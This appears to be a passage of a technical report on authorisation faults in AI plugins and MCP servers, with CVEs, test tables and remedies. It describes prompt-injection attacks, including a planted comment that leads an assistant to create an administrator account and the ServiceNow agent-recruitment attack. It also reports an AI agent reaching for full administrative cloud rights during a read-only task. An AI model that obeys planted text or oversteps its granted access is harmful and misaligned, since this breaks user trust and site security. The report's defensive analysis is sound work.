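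Among the classified servers, popular ones were secure less often. Of the 66 with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks from users), 23 were secure (34.8%), compared with 48.1% of those with 50 or fewer. But another 20 servers with more than 1,000 stars were not classified, and if all of them were secure, the share would rise to 50%. The result is good evidence that popular servers have the same problem, though it only weakly suggests that they have it more often.

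Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 MCP projects with more than 1,000 stars. Eight had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. That is about 9%, far below the 65% of popular servers that MCPAuthChecker flagged as insecure, but the 9% covers only problems with this one severe consequence. It is also better supported, because developers of some of the projects confirmed the faults. For two of the eight, other people had already reported similar problems and obtained CVE numbers.

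### Why this is not a count of missing role checks

The study assumes that a legitimate user has already authorised the server and that an attacker can send calls to it. A server on a laptop may therefore count as insecure even if only its owner can reach it. The study doesn't separate such servers from those that serve many people, so 46.4% is not the chance that a given company's server is open to attack.

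The study measures whether a server distinguishes between callers at all. A server that doesn't can't apply roles either, so most AuthNone and AuthCache servers would fail if somebody connected them to a host platform with several roles. Some of the 2,554 servers classified as secure would probably fail too, because a server can distinguish between callers and still let a Subscriber call an administrator's function. AI Engine 3.4.9, for example, validated each user's OAuth token but ignored the user's role, so a program that looks for a check tied to the caller could easily classify it as secure.

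The paper's recommended fix is also out of date, because it ties the user's token to an MCP session, and the July 2026 revision of MCP no longer has sessions.

### Other counts from 2025 and 2026

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. These flaws concern how a client obtains a token. For example, a server might accept an attacker's address as the place to send a login code. Such flaws could let someone impersonate an administrator, but finding them doesn't show what a Subscriber's genuine token can do.

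*Exposed by Design* (2026) shows how hard it is to define the population for such a count. In July 2026 its team confirmed about 640 active MCP servers on the internet and audited 414 of them. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third of four searches, 193 were missing from the fourth, three days later, so a rate measured one week may not hold the next. The study also cites an estimate of over 21,000 MCP-related addresses worldwide, so the 640 may not be typical.

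*Security study based on the Chatgptplugin system* (2025) comes closer to answering the question. It sent requests disguised as legitimate ones to plugins in ChatGPT's plugin system, which OpenAI has since retired. Of the plugins with usable descriptions, 173 answered and 172 did not. An answer isn't necessarily a fault, since a plugin that reports the weather can safely answer anyone. In 8 cases, the plugin required a valid token but did not properly separate what different token holders could do. These cases resemble AI Engine's OAuth fault, but the study describes them too briefly to confirm the same cause.

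The available figures for WordPress count published vulnerabilities. WPVulnerability's *WordPress vulnerabilities in 2026* (2026) reports 59,713 records in its database on 21 November, 91% of them in plugins. According to WPVulnerability's *How dangerous are WordPress vulnerabilities?* (2026), published ten days later, researchers and vendors disclosed 12,986 vulnerabilities from January to November, 15% more than in all of 2025. Reports of cross-site scripting and request forgery fell, while reports of authorisation, privilege and injection flaws rose.

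Much of the growth in reports comes from bug bounty programmes and from more people searching, according to WPVulnerability, so it doesn't necessarily mean that plugins are getting worse. An attacker needed no account for 57.2% of the scored vulnerabilities in 2026, and the remaining 5,400 or so did require one. Those include the cases where a plugin mistakes a login for permission, along with many unrelated faults, so 5,400 is a rough upper limit on the number of such cases among the year's scored vulnerabilities. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many plugins handle permissions correctly, which the database doesn't record.

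Attackers exploit such faults. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) names broken access control as the most exploited type of vulnerability in the attacks the company blocked in 2025. Patchstack has an interest in the subject because it sells protection against these attacks. But it plausibly explains that a request from a logged-in user who lacks permission looks like ordinary traffic, so a firewall that searches for suspicious text does not detect it.

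The most direct evidence about host platforms comes from *Suspected Until Inspected*, in which Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) searched 57 popular open-source applications that have several kinds of user. They found 112 previously unknown access-control faults in 44 of the applications and confirmed each one on a local copy with two low-privilege accounts. Strapi had 12 faults, and Mattermost's Boards plugin had one. The code had no check in 40 of the 112 cases and checked the wrong thing in most of the others.

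The result of 44 out of 57 makes it hard to believe that a typical extension developer gets permissions right without testing, since the projects studied have a median of 23,600 GitHub stars and many people reading their code. It is not a rate for missing role checks in plugins, because the faults are mostly at the object level and the team chose popular projects instead of drawing a random sample.

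### Twelve tests for one plugin

A site owner can test a particular plugin directly. The example plugin requires 12 tests, one for each pair of role and function. A developer should run them on a copy of the site, with one account for each role.

| Function | Subscriber | Editor | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read post | 1. Receives the text | 2. Receives the text | 3. Receives the text |
| Edit post | 4. Refused, text unchanged | 5. Text changes | 6. Text changes |
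| Create user | 7. Refused, no new account | 8. Refused, no new account | 9. New account exists |
| Change setting | 10. Refused, old value remains | 11. Refused, old value remains | 12. New value stored |

Because of faults like Legal Hold's, testing each refusal means checking both the plugin's reply and the state of the site afterwards. The seven permitted calls are also needed, because a plugin that refuses everyone would pass the other five tests.

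The three roles in the table are enough for the example site but not for most real ones. Sucuri's *Vulnerability & Patch Roundup* (2026) lists a fault in the WordPress plugin AI Agent by SiteGround that let users with the Contributor role or above upload media because an authorisation check was missing. By default, Contributors can write posts but not upload files. Tests with only a Subscriber, an Editor and an Administrator could have missed the fault, because it did not affect Subscribers and the other two roles can upload files anyway. The test table therefore needs to include every role on the site, including custom ones.

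### The same tests through every way in

Each combination of route, credential and version is a separate way to gain access, so each needs its own test. A developer who had tested AI Engine with a Subscriber's OAuth token as well as a Subscriber's login would have found the 2026 fault. Google's MCP Toolbox needed the same tests in its older protocol versions.

Suppose the example plugin's REST API accepts a login cookie or an application password, and its MCP server accepts an application password or an OAuth token in each of four protocol versions. That makes 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 ways in. A short loop can run the whole table through all of them:

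```
for way_in in ways_in:
    for role, function, should_work in the_12_pairs:
        site = fresh_copy()
        reply = site.call(way_in, role, function)
        should_change = should_work and function != "read_post"
        expect(reply.succeeded == should_work)
        expect(site.changed == should_change)
```

A fresh copy stops one test from affecting the next, but it also hides the AuthCache fault. If the server stores an Administrator's authorisation and reuses it for later callers, a fresh copy will still correctly refuse a Subscriber, because no Administrator has called it yet. So the developer should repeat the five refusal tests on a server that an Administrator has just used.

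Testing access to other people's objects requires two more accounts, both with the Author role. The first Author should be able to edit their own post and read their own draft, but not the second Author's.

| Tests | For each way in | For 10 ways in | Calls that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and function | 12 | 120 | 50 |
| Own and other people's posts | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| Refusals after an Administrator's call | 5 | 50 | 50 |
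| Total | 21 | 210 | 120 |

A computer can run 210 small tests within minutes if it can copy the site quickly. Most of the effort goes into deciding what each role should be allowed to do. The tests cover only the functions and entry points that somebody has listed, and the list has to grow with every release, as Jenkins' fourth unprotected tool showed.

Automated dynamic testing is meant to work without the list of expected results. A program sends the same requests from different accounts and compares the responses. Matching responses probably indicate a fault when a Subscriber and an Administrator both receive a page of user records, but not when both receive a public post. Such programs also examine only the addresses they can reach, as Yang and colleagues note.

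### Searching the code for a missing check

Static analysis examines code without running it. A static analysis tool can list privileged operations, such as creating an account, trace which functions lead to them, and report any path that lacks a permission check. *Software Vulnerability Analysis Across Programming Language and Program Representation Landscapes* (2025), a survey, describes several research tools that work this way.

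Other tools look for inconsistent checks. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes MACE, which works out what authorisation an application's database operations need, then verifies that the application enforces it consistently. This should suit uneven checks like Grackle's. Yang and colleagues found the Mattermost fault by this kind of comparison. The Boards plugin checked that a caller owned a comment before deleting or changing it, but not before restoring a deleted one.

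General-purpose scanners did poorly at detecting broken access control in two tests this autumn, which is hard to reconcile with the same repair paper's description of such detection as "relatively mature". For *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) collected 30 published access-control faults, 10 of them classed as missing authorisation, from 25 applications. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used scanners, found none of the 30, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings. Yang and colleagues tested Semgrep on code from before and after developers had repaired it. Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, so its warnings were almost unrelated to the fault.

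Duarte and colleagues explain why scanners have trouble finding missing permission checks. A scanner can use the same rule for database injection in every application, because user input should never alter a query. Permission rules have to vary, because invoices may be private in one application and shared in another. A scanner can therefore detect a login check but can't determine whether the function also needs a permission check.

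The problem lies more in the general rules than in the scanning software. MCPAuthChecker and the rules Daniel Beck wrote for Jenkins both run on CodeQL, and Beck's rules did find faults. Someone who knows the host can write a useful rule, such as one that reports any WordPress plugin code that creates an account without first calling current_user_can(). That rule would find the most dangerous kind of missing function-level check, but not a check that names the wrong permission.

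### AI models as auditors

A language model can often infer from the code what a function is supposed to protect, but Duarte and colleagues found that the model needs to work through the application systematically. They gave an agent an entire repository and up to 200 turns to find access-control faults. It found 3 of the 30 faults. It used 59 turns on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it treated the work as finished.

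ABSENTIA, their own system, uses the same model but first maps every route in the application. An agent then examines one route at a time. It lists what the route should guarantee, finds the code that enforces each guarantee and tries to describe a request that would violate that guarantee. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 faults and stopped reporting 17 of them once the developers had fixed them. It missed 3 faults because their routes were not on the map, and 8 because the agent reasoned incorrectly about routes it had read.

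In FLINT, a system by Yang and colleagues, a model lists the data that a function touches and cites the lines that protect it. A conventional program then verifies those lines. The model can flag a suspected problem but can't dismiss one. The researchers compared FLINT with scanners and ordinary coding agents on 69 functions, each before and after a public fix.

| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
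|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (no Go code) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Same model, same code, one question | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

A method tells a pair apart if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. The two coding agents told more pairs apart than FLINT, even though they ran on the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. FLINT did better on 41 faults that its own team had discovered, pointing to the right line in 28, compared with 21 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex CLI. That set somewhat favours FLINT, because the team ran FLINT on the same data while developing it.

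These agents did much better than the one that found 3 of 30 faults, probably because their task was easier. Yang and colleagues asked about one named function at a time, while Duarte and colleagues' unguided agent had to choose what to read. Someone auditing a plugin with fifty tools should therefore ask about each one separately. At Claude Code's measured 0.19 yuan and 167 seconds per function, that would cost less than ten yuan and take a little over two hours. Neither team tested PHP code, the language of WordPress plugins, so accuracy could differ there.

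A model may also accept code that only looks like a check. Yang and colleagues describe a function for deleting access tokens whose permission test had a suitable name but approved every caller. The model reported no problem, and when they asked whether the code restricted deletion, it cited that test. FLINT's verifier rejected the test because the test never read the stored token.

False alarms are the main drawback. A second model confirmed only 51% of ABSENTIA's findings. On five whole applications, FLINT issued definite warnings about 385 of 786 functions, so it has to rank the warnings. The FLINT team read all 24 in the highest category and judged 8 real or plausible, 7 minor and 9 wrong. A stronger model doesn't automatically help. When the team replaced its model with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of pairs FLINT told apart fell from 62.8% to 29.6%, partly because they had written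 the prompts for the smaller model.

Outsiders can use these methods too. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a journalist without coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a fault in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 installations. The work took six hours. The fault was a cross-site request forgery, not a missing role check. Patchstack, whose database lists the fault, reports a significant rise in incomplete or invalid AI-generated reports during 2025. Plugin developers can therefore expect more real findings from outsiders, along with more reports that waste their time.

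A developer can use the same tests as before to separate real findings from false ones. An ABSENTIA report lists the guarantee, the relevant code and the kind of request that would break the guarantee, which is nearly enough to write a test. If the test shows that a low-ranking account can do something forbidden, the finding is real, and the developer keeps the test in the suite after the repair.

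## Whether the check knows the object and the account behind the call

Suppose the example site belongs to a newspaper with two Editors, one for sport and one for politics, and the owner lets each edit only their own section. Each section has 100 posts, so there are 2 × 200 = 400 pairs of Editor and post, and the plugin should allow the edit in only 200 of them. A plugin that passes all 12 tests of role and function can still allow all 400, because both Editors have a role that may edit posts.

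In WordPress, the right check and the wrong one look almost the same. `current_user_can('edit_posts')` tests whether the caller may edit posts at all, while `current_user_can('edit_post', 17)` tests whether the caller may edit post 17. For the second check, WordPress looks up the post's author, status and type, and the newspaper can use a filter to add its rule about sections. But the developer has to know which post the call concerns, and an AI feature often reads more than the user can see on the screen.

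### Private threads in Mattermost

Mattermost can rewrite a user's message with an AI model. Anyone allowed to write messages can reasonably use this feature, so checking only whether a user may call it would not block anyone. But a rewrite request could also involve a thread, presumably so the model could fit the message to the conversation. OSV's *CVE-2026-5163* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that Mattermost did not verify that the caller belonged to the thread's channel. A logged-in user could therefore read threads in private channels and in other people's direct messages. The severity score was 6.5. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5163* (2026) lists versions 11.5.0 and 11.5.1 as affected and 11.5.2 as unaffected.

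An earlier Mattermost fault depended on when the check took place. In CVE-2025-49810, versions 10.5.0 to 10.5.8 did not check access at the time of reading, so a user could read a thread through posts made by the AI feature (GCVE, 2025). The entry's title includes the phrase "persistent access", which suggests that users could still read threads after losing the right to, for example after leaving a channel. If so, a check made when the AI wrote its summary could have been correct then but out of date by the time a user read the summary.

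Version 10.5.9 fixed the fault. In general, software that stores AI summaries can record which thread each one came from and check the reader's access to that thread every time they open the summary. This requires an extra lookup, and people who leave a channel also lose the summaries they requested themselves, which some will think is a bug.

### Translating an article and everything attached to it

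Drupal, another system for managing website content, stores pages, comments and other items as "entities". An entity has fields, such as a title or an internal note, and can refer to other entities. Each field and each referenced entity may have its own access rules.

Drupal's advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2 September 2026) describes a fault in AI Translate, a part of Drupal's AI module that translates entities automatically. AI Translate did not sufficiently check access to the entity, its fields or the entities it referred to. Suppose an article is open to all staff but refers to a legal note that only two people may read. A check on the article alone would pass, and the translation could then include the note. The fault, CVE-2026-84912, affected versions before 1.3.13, and versions from 1.4.0 up to but not including 1.4.8.

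Three months later, *AI Content Translator* (2026), an advisory of 2 December, reported a similar gap in another Drupal module. Users with the permission "Translate content with AI" could start translations of content they were not allowed to view or translate. The module had a function-level permission, but an administrator who granted it to a translator probably did not mean to give access to all the site's content. The module also let users change the wording of the site's interface without the separate permission for doing so. Version 1.0.2 fixed the fault.

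Drupal's security team rated both faults moderately critical, at 13 and 14 points out of 25, and judged that each could expose some non-public data and alter some data. The December fault affected every configuration of its module, but a site could close the September one by changing its configuration.

### What AI Engine accepted as ownership

AI Engine, whose user tools failed to check the target account on a WordPress network, also had object-level faults in how it handled posts and files. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111041* (2026) reports that, before version 3.7.9, anyone with at least the Editor role could use the plugin's media functions to modify posts they had no permission to edit, or to change a post's type. This matters little on an ordinary blog, because WordPress already lets Editors edit everyone's posts. But WordPress also stores pages, menus and many plugins' records as posts of different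 types, some of which are meant to be off limits to Editors. On the newspaper's site, for example, the sports Editor could have altered the political pages.

File ownership is harder to check in the plugin's chatbot, because many of its users are guests with no account. When a guest asks to delete a file they uploaded, the plugin needs other evidence that the file is theirs. *CVE-2026-16953* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that AI Engine before version 3.6.4 relied solely on a session value that the visitor's browser sent. Someone who obtained another guest's session value and the reference to a file could delete that file.

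The method can work, since a login cookie is also a value that the browser sends, but only if the site keeps the value secret and gives each visitor a different one. AI Engine's changelog shows a problem with both. Until version 3.5.2, released on 22 May 2026, the plugin wrote the session value into the page for visitors who had not logged in. Many sites store copies of their pages to save time, so all of a page's visitors could receive the same value.

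Wordfence's *Ai Engine <= 2.9.5* (2025) describes an earlier fault in which the functions for listing and deleting uploaded files had no permission check, so a stranger could list and delete other people's files. The later fault required the attacker to learn two values first, and INCIBE gives it a severity of 4.8, compared with 6.5 for the earlier one.

The changelog for summer 2026 lists several similar repairs. Version 3.5.5 stopped one logged-in user from taking over another's chatbot discussion. Version 3.6.3 stopped chatbots from drawing on a draft or private post that the visitor could not read, much the same mistake as Mattermost's. Three of ten AI Engine faults that Wordfence dated between 30 July and 30 September 2026 have "Insecure Direct Object Reference" in their titles, the usual name for code that accepts an object's number without checking who may use it. The fault in the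 user tools is a fourth example.

Some developers rely on identifiers that nobody could guess. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, gives each uploaded file a long random identifier. GCVE (2026) reports that in versions up to 1.14.1, any logged-in user who had a file's identifier could read up to 3,000 characters of the document, even if it belonged to another customer. Almost anyone could log in, because Dify's cloud service lets people register for free. Identifiers also appear in logs, links and messages, where people do not treat them as secrets.

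### How much a check can know in advance

A gateway or a check at the entrance could also look at objects. Before it forwards a call to edit post 17, a gateway could check with WordPress whether this Editor may edit that post. That would work, but it would require one more request per call and a gateway that can interpret each tool's inputs. It becomes difficult when the call does not name everything the function will read or change.

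| How the function reaches the object | Example | Can a check know the object before the function runs? |
|---|---|---|
| The caller names it | Post 17 | Yes |
| A named object refers to it | The legal note attached to an article | Only by reading the article first |
| A search or query finds it | Every post that mentions a minister | No, unless the check performs the search |

AI features often search and follow references, because a model gives better answers with more context. The object-level check therefore belongs in the code that fetches each item, or behind it. A shared layer can do this check if every function has to fetch its data through that layer, but not if the layer receives only the incoming call.

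Apache Superset is an open-source program for charts and dashboards. According to its *MCP Server Deployment & Authentication*, an AI application that adds charts to a dashboard needs access to each chart and to the data behind it. The caller may also supply its own layout, which can refer to other charts. Superset therefore requires every chart in the layout to be in the list that the tool checks, even if the chart is disconnected from the rest of the layout.

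### The right check on the wrong account

Suppose the example plugin runs as a separate MCP server and calls WordPress with an Administrator's application password. The sports Editor's AI application sends the server a request to edit post 118, which is about politics, and the server forwards it to WordPress. WordPress correctly performs an object-level check, confirms that an Administrator may edit post 118, and saves the change. The post's revision history also attributes the change to the Administrator.

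A service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. It is convenient because the developer sets up one password and every call works. But the backend, the system that holds the data, receives every call from the same account, so it cannot apply different permissions to different users. Grackle's backend had this problem with its full-access key.

mcp-pinot shows how far the exposure can go. It is an MCP server for Apache Pinot, a database that companies use to analyse large amounts of data quickly. OSV's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026) reports that versions up to 3.0.1 started, by default, with authentication off and accepted connections from other machines on the network. Anyone who could reach the server could run queries, create table structures and change table settings, because mcp-pinot forwarded each call with its own Pinot credentials. The fault has the highest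 possible severity, 10.0, and version 3.1.0 fixed it.

The immediate fault here was the missing login, and OSV files the case under missing authentication, so it is not evidence that developers confuse "logged in" with "allowed". The service account made the mistake worse. Even if Pinot had a strict password, strangers did not need it, because mcp-pinot supplied it on their behalf. Permit.io, a vendor of authorisation software, makes this point in *CVE-2026-49257* and adds that the damage depended on what the service account was allowed to do.

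A login on mcp-pinot would not by itself identify the caller to Pinot. Drio's *Apache Pinot MCP Server MCP server*, a registry listing for version 4.0.0, still shows settings for one Pinot username, password and token. A listing is weak evidence of how the code behaves, but if Pinot receives only those settings, it cannot distinguish between two employees with different rights. mcp-pinot also has an optional filter that limits which tables its tools can reach. According to a copy of the documentation in Glama's *Pinot MCP Server*, the filter comes from a file that the operator names in the server's settings. The filter can block everyone from a payroll table, but a single list cannot restrict that table to the finance department.

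### Acting as the user

The most direct remedy is for the extension to do everything as the user who made the call. A plugin inside WordPress needs little extra work to do this, because WordPress has already identified the user. A separate MCP server has to identify the user from a token on each call and then run its functions under that user's account.

Superset's built-in MCP server checks each call against the permissions of the user behind it. Each tool declares the permissions it needs, and the same role rules apply as in Superset's web pages. If a rule hides certain rows of a table from a user, it also hides them from the user's AI application. Superset's action log records the tool, user and time of each call, so an administrator can later find out who asked for a chart. If the server used a service account instead, the log would show that same account for every call.

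One of Superset's tools lists what the user can see. Superset rebuilds the list on each call and never stores it, so a dashboard disappears from the list as soon as the user loses access to it. Mattermost's AI posts had no such permission check at the time of reading.

This freshness makes caching dangerous. Superset can store the answers of tools that only read data, but it doesn't record who asked, and it looks for a stored answer before it checks permissions. Apache Superset warns that "a shared cache can return one caller's response to another". Caching is therefore off by default, and to enable it an administrator must also switch on an option whose name begins with "dangerously". Caching suits only a server where every request comes from the same user. A developer could avoid the problem by storing a separate copy for each user, but 500 users who look at the same dashboard could then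 need up to 500 copies instead of one.

Every user also needs an account on the host with suitable roles, and somebody has to keep those roles accurate. Superset lets operators avoid this work with a setting that removes all permission checks from its MCP tools. Its documentation reserves the setting for isolated systems where every user is a trusted administrator. If an operator disables authentication, they must name one account for Superset to use for every caller, which then works as a service account.

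### Passing the user's identity to the backend

Acting as the user is harder if the data is in another system with its own accounts. To pass on the user's identity, the extension can either swap the user's token for one the backend accepts, using the token exchange that Jones and colleagues standardised, or keep its own service account and name the user in each request. In the second case, the backend applies that user's permissions.

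The second way is much easier to build, but the backend has to trust whatever name the extension sends, so an attacker who takes over the extension can send an administrator's name. With token exchange, the attacker gets only the tokens that pass through the extension while they control it, and narrow tokens would limit the damage further.

Token exchange needs an authorisation server that supports it, a backend that accepts the resulting tokens, and code in the extension to obtain them. Not every product has all three. ActiveViam, which makes the data-analysis software Atoti, states in its documentation that its MCP server validates the caller's token but does not exchange tokens for downstream services. An operator who needs token exchange has to add it separately.

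The extension must also keep each user's token separate. If an AI application makes 40 calls to one backend, a new exchange for each call adds 40 requests, so it makes sense to store the token until it expires. But storing one token for the whole server recreates the AuthCache fault.

### Checking again at the data

A backend that knows the user can make the last decision itself, close to the data. Pinot has been able to do this for individual rows since version 1.4.0. Apache Pinot's *Access Control* describes the method. When a query arrives, Pinot identifies the account behind it, looks up any row filters for that account and table, and adds them to the query before running it. If an employee may see only European orders, the change looks like this:

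```
the tool sends:  SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
Pinot runs:      SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE region = 'EU'
```

The tool's developer cannot forget this check, because it is outside the tool. It also covers objects that nobody could list in advance, because the filter applies to any rows the query would otherwise return. A check on the tool's name could not cover those objects when an AI model writes its own queries.

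Some Pinot functions read rows from a second table, which a row filter on the first table does not cover. Pinot's single-stage query engine therefore rejects queries that use any of three such functions if the caller has row filters on the table, so some legitimate analyses fail. Pinot also reports the total number of records as 0 to these callers, because the true total would reveal something about the rows they cannot see. If a filter contains a mistake and Pinot cannot apply it, the query fails instead of running unfiltered.

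The row filter also slows queries. Pinot evaluates it before the rest of the query, and must scan far more data if the filtered column has no index (a lookup structure that speeds up searches). Operators can add indexes, which take up storage, and Pinot reports how long the filtering took.

None of this is on by default. Pinot's standard setting allows everything, as Jupyter's default authoriser does. The filters also depend on the account that sends the query, so if mcp-pinot sends every query from one service account, every caller gets that account's filters. If the account has none, Pinot runs the query unchanged.

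| Remedy | What the backend can refuse | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Act as the user | Whatever this user may not do | Accounts and roles for everyone; no shared cache |
| Exchange the user's token | Whatever this user may not do | An authorisation server and backend that support it; separate stored tokens |
| Add the user's name to the request | Whatever the named user may not do | The backend must trust the extension to name the right user |
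| Check again at the data | Rows or items closed to the account it sees | Slower or rejected queries; useless for telling users apart behind a service account |

The check at the data cannot replace the other remedies, because it needs one of them to identify the user. Permit.io recommends checking first who may call which tool, and then what that caller may do in Pinot. It sells a gateway for the first check, but its advice to add the second is sound. If mcp-pinot had passed on a real user's identity, Pinot could have checked that user's permissions even when the MCP server let the wrong person in. But mcp-pinot required no login, so it had no identity to pass on.

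For a plugin that runs inside its host platform, acting as the user is nearly always the best choice, since the host has already logged the user in. A service account is harmless if everybody who can call the plugin may see and change the same data. It is also hard to avoid for a job that runs when no user is logged in. The operator can then give the account only the rights that the job needs. For example, a nightly report on European orders can run from an account that reads one table with one row filter, and it doesn't need a password that allows changes to table settings.

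## Whether a user's permissions are enough when a model chooses the call

Suppose an Administrator of the example site asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's comments. In one of those comments, a Subscriber has asked the assistant to create a new administrator account. If the model complies, the plugin receives a create-user call with the Administrator's token. Administrators may create users, so the plugin allows the call, and the log records the Administrator as the caller.

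This is prompt injection, the attack that AGENTCAP defends against. The model receives both the user's request and the comments as text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so it may follow planted text as an instruction. The assistant then becomes a confused deputy, using the Administrator's authority on behalf of a Subscriber.

In 2025, the security firm AppOmni demonstrated an attack on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for help desks and other internal services. According to CyberScoop, users with limited permissions could plant instructions in data fields that AI agents later processed for users with broader permissions. The agent could then recruit other agents with more useful tools. The Hacker News (2025) reports that, by default, the agents ran with the permissions of whoever had started the interaction, not those of the person who planted the text. ServiceNow replied that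 the system worked as intended and made the risks clearer in its documentation.

### Exactly the user's permissions, or fewer

Giving an agent exactly its user's permissions is practical because the host can reuse its existing user rules instead of maintaining a separate set for agents, which could introduce errors. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend that employees sign in to each server with their own accounts. A company-wide token hides who made each call, as a service account does, and replacing it means updating everyone's settings. With separate sign-ins, the company can remove one person's access without affecting anyone else's.

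The case for giving a model fewer permissions than its user has is based on what the user asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every important action should be traceable to a person and stay within what that person delegated. An Administrator who asks for a summary of comments has delegated reading them, but not creating accounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends limiting an agent's permissions to its current task.

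A user's permissions can be much broader than a task requires. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every code repository its user can access. The paper also cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which 6 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

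Excess permissions can cause trouble even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it.

A token can identify both the Administrator and the assistant while allowing only one action, so accountability doesn't require giving them the same permissions. The argument that shared permissions are simpler is harder to answer, since limiting the assistant's permissions requires somebody to decide what each task needs.

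### Offering a tool and authorising a call

A developer can limit an agent by choosing which tools to offer the model. This works well for an agent that summarises comments, because it doesn't need the create-user tool. It works less well for a shop's assistant that handles refunds, because it needs the same refund tool that an attacker wants to use. The developer then has to authorise each call by deciding whether that particular refund, for that amount, may go to that account.

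Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such a decision in the public source code of three products: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are software libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. The June audit followed each call from the model's output to the tool.

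| Product | Limits by default | Treatment of the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Which tools the agent has | Usually checks their format, then runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | Which tools the agent has | Passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Which actions the agent and its Stripe key may use | Forwards the amount, customer and other values |

None of the three compares the values with a policy by default. A format check accepts any account number that is text of the right kind, including an attacker's.

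By design, the products leave this check to the integrator, the developer who builds an application with them. Mellafe Zuvic therefore treats the gap as a problem to fix with better defaults and reports no CVE. The design is defensible because a general-purpose library can't determine which accounts a shop may pay. The library could still block a payment tool until the integrator supplies a rule, much as WordPress's Abilities API requires a permission callback. The audit didn't cover how Stripe's remote MCP server works internally, and that server may check more.

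### One refund through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a policy enforcement point that checks the values in a call as well as the tool's name. The operator writes the policy in advance, and no part of it may come from a model, because text that misled the model could then change the policy along with the call.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant reads a complaint and proposes a €40 refund to account C-17. The shop's policy lists its customers' accounts and caps each refund at €100.

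| Stage | Test | The €40 refund | A call that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the policy list this tool? | Yes | A new tool that nobody has added |
| Allowed values | Is the account on the list? | C-17 is | An account named in planted text |
| Money ceiling | Is the amount a number from 0 to 100? | 40 is | €4,000 |
| Protection against repeats | Has trusted software supplied a key for this payment? | Yes | A call without a key |
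| Default deny | Has every test passed? | Yes, so the refund goes ahead | Any call that causes an error |

If planted text leads the model to replace C-17 with an attacker's account, ScopeGate refuses the call at the second stage.

In an early version, the third stage refused only amounts above the ceiling. This mistakenly let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because NaN is not greater than any number. The present version requires a finite number within the range.

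The key in the fourth stage is a label that lets a payment service recognise a second copy of the same request. ScopeGate only checks that the key exists, so the payment service still has to detect the repeat.

The policy also does not prevent fraud within its limits. If the shop owes C-17 €40, a refund of €90 still passes every stage. So do twenty refunds of €90 with twenty different keys, which cost the shop €1,800. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such totals as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. A shop could reduce the risk by setting a daily limit and comparing each refund with the original order, but it would have to write both rules itself.

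### How ScopeGate did in tests

In tests on simulated payments, ScopeGate blocked all 48 fixed attack cases, which included altered account names, wrong data types and missing keys. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model attack it for 40 rounds and told the model why each call had failed. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. It allowed all 10 harmless calls.

A program that compares an account with a list ought to refuse every account that isn't on it, so the attack results mainly confirm that the code works as written. The ten harmless calls are weak evidence of how often ScopeGate would obstruct real work, because if it wrongly refused a quarter of harmless calls, it would still have about a 6% chance of allowing ten in a row. In a real shop, wrong refusals would depend mostly on how well the operator kept the list up to date. One author built the control,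 wrote the attacks and ran the tests, so someone else still needs to test ScopeGate.

The audit also reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call after reading planted text. The mean rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. These are rates of attempts in a closed test environment, not of breaches. Rates varied widely between models, from GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model that made the attempt every time, to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a flagship that never did.

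A July 2026 test of newer models found lower attack success rates. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models under auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each call. Without that check, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% without it. The comparison between the companies should be read with some caution because Anthropic paid for the test and Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model.

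These results make prompt injection look much less urgent for someone who uses only the strongest models. An extension developer usually can't count on that, because any user may connect an AI application that runs on a cheaper model.

### How much the values matter

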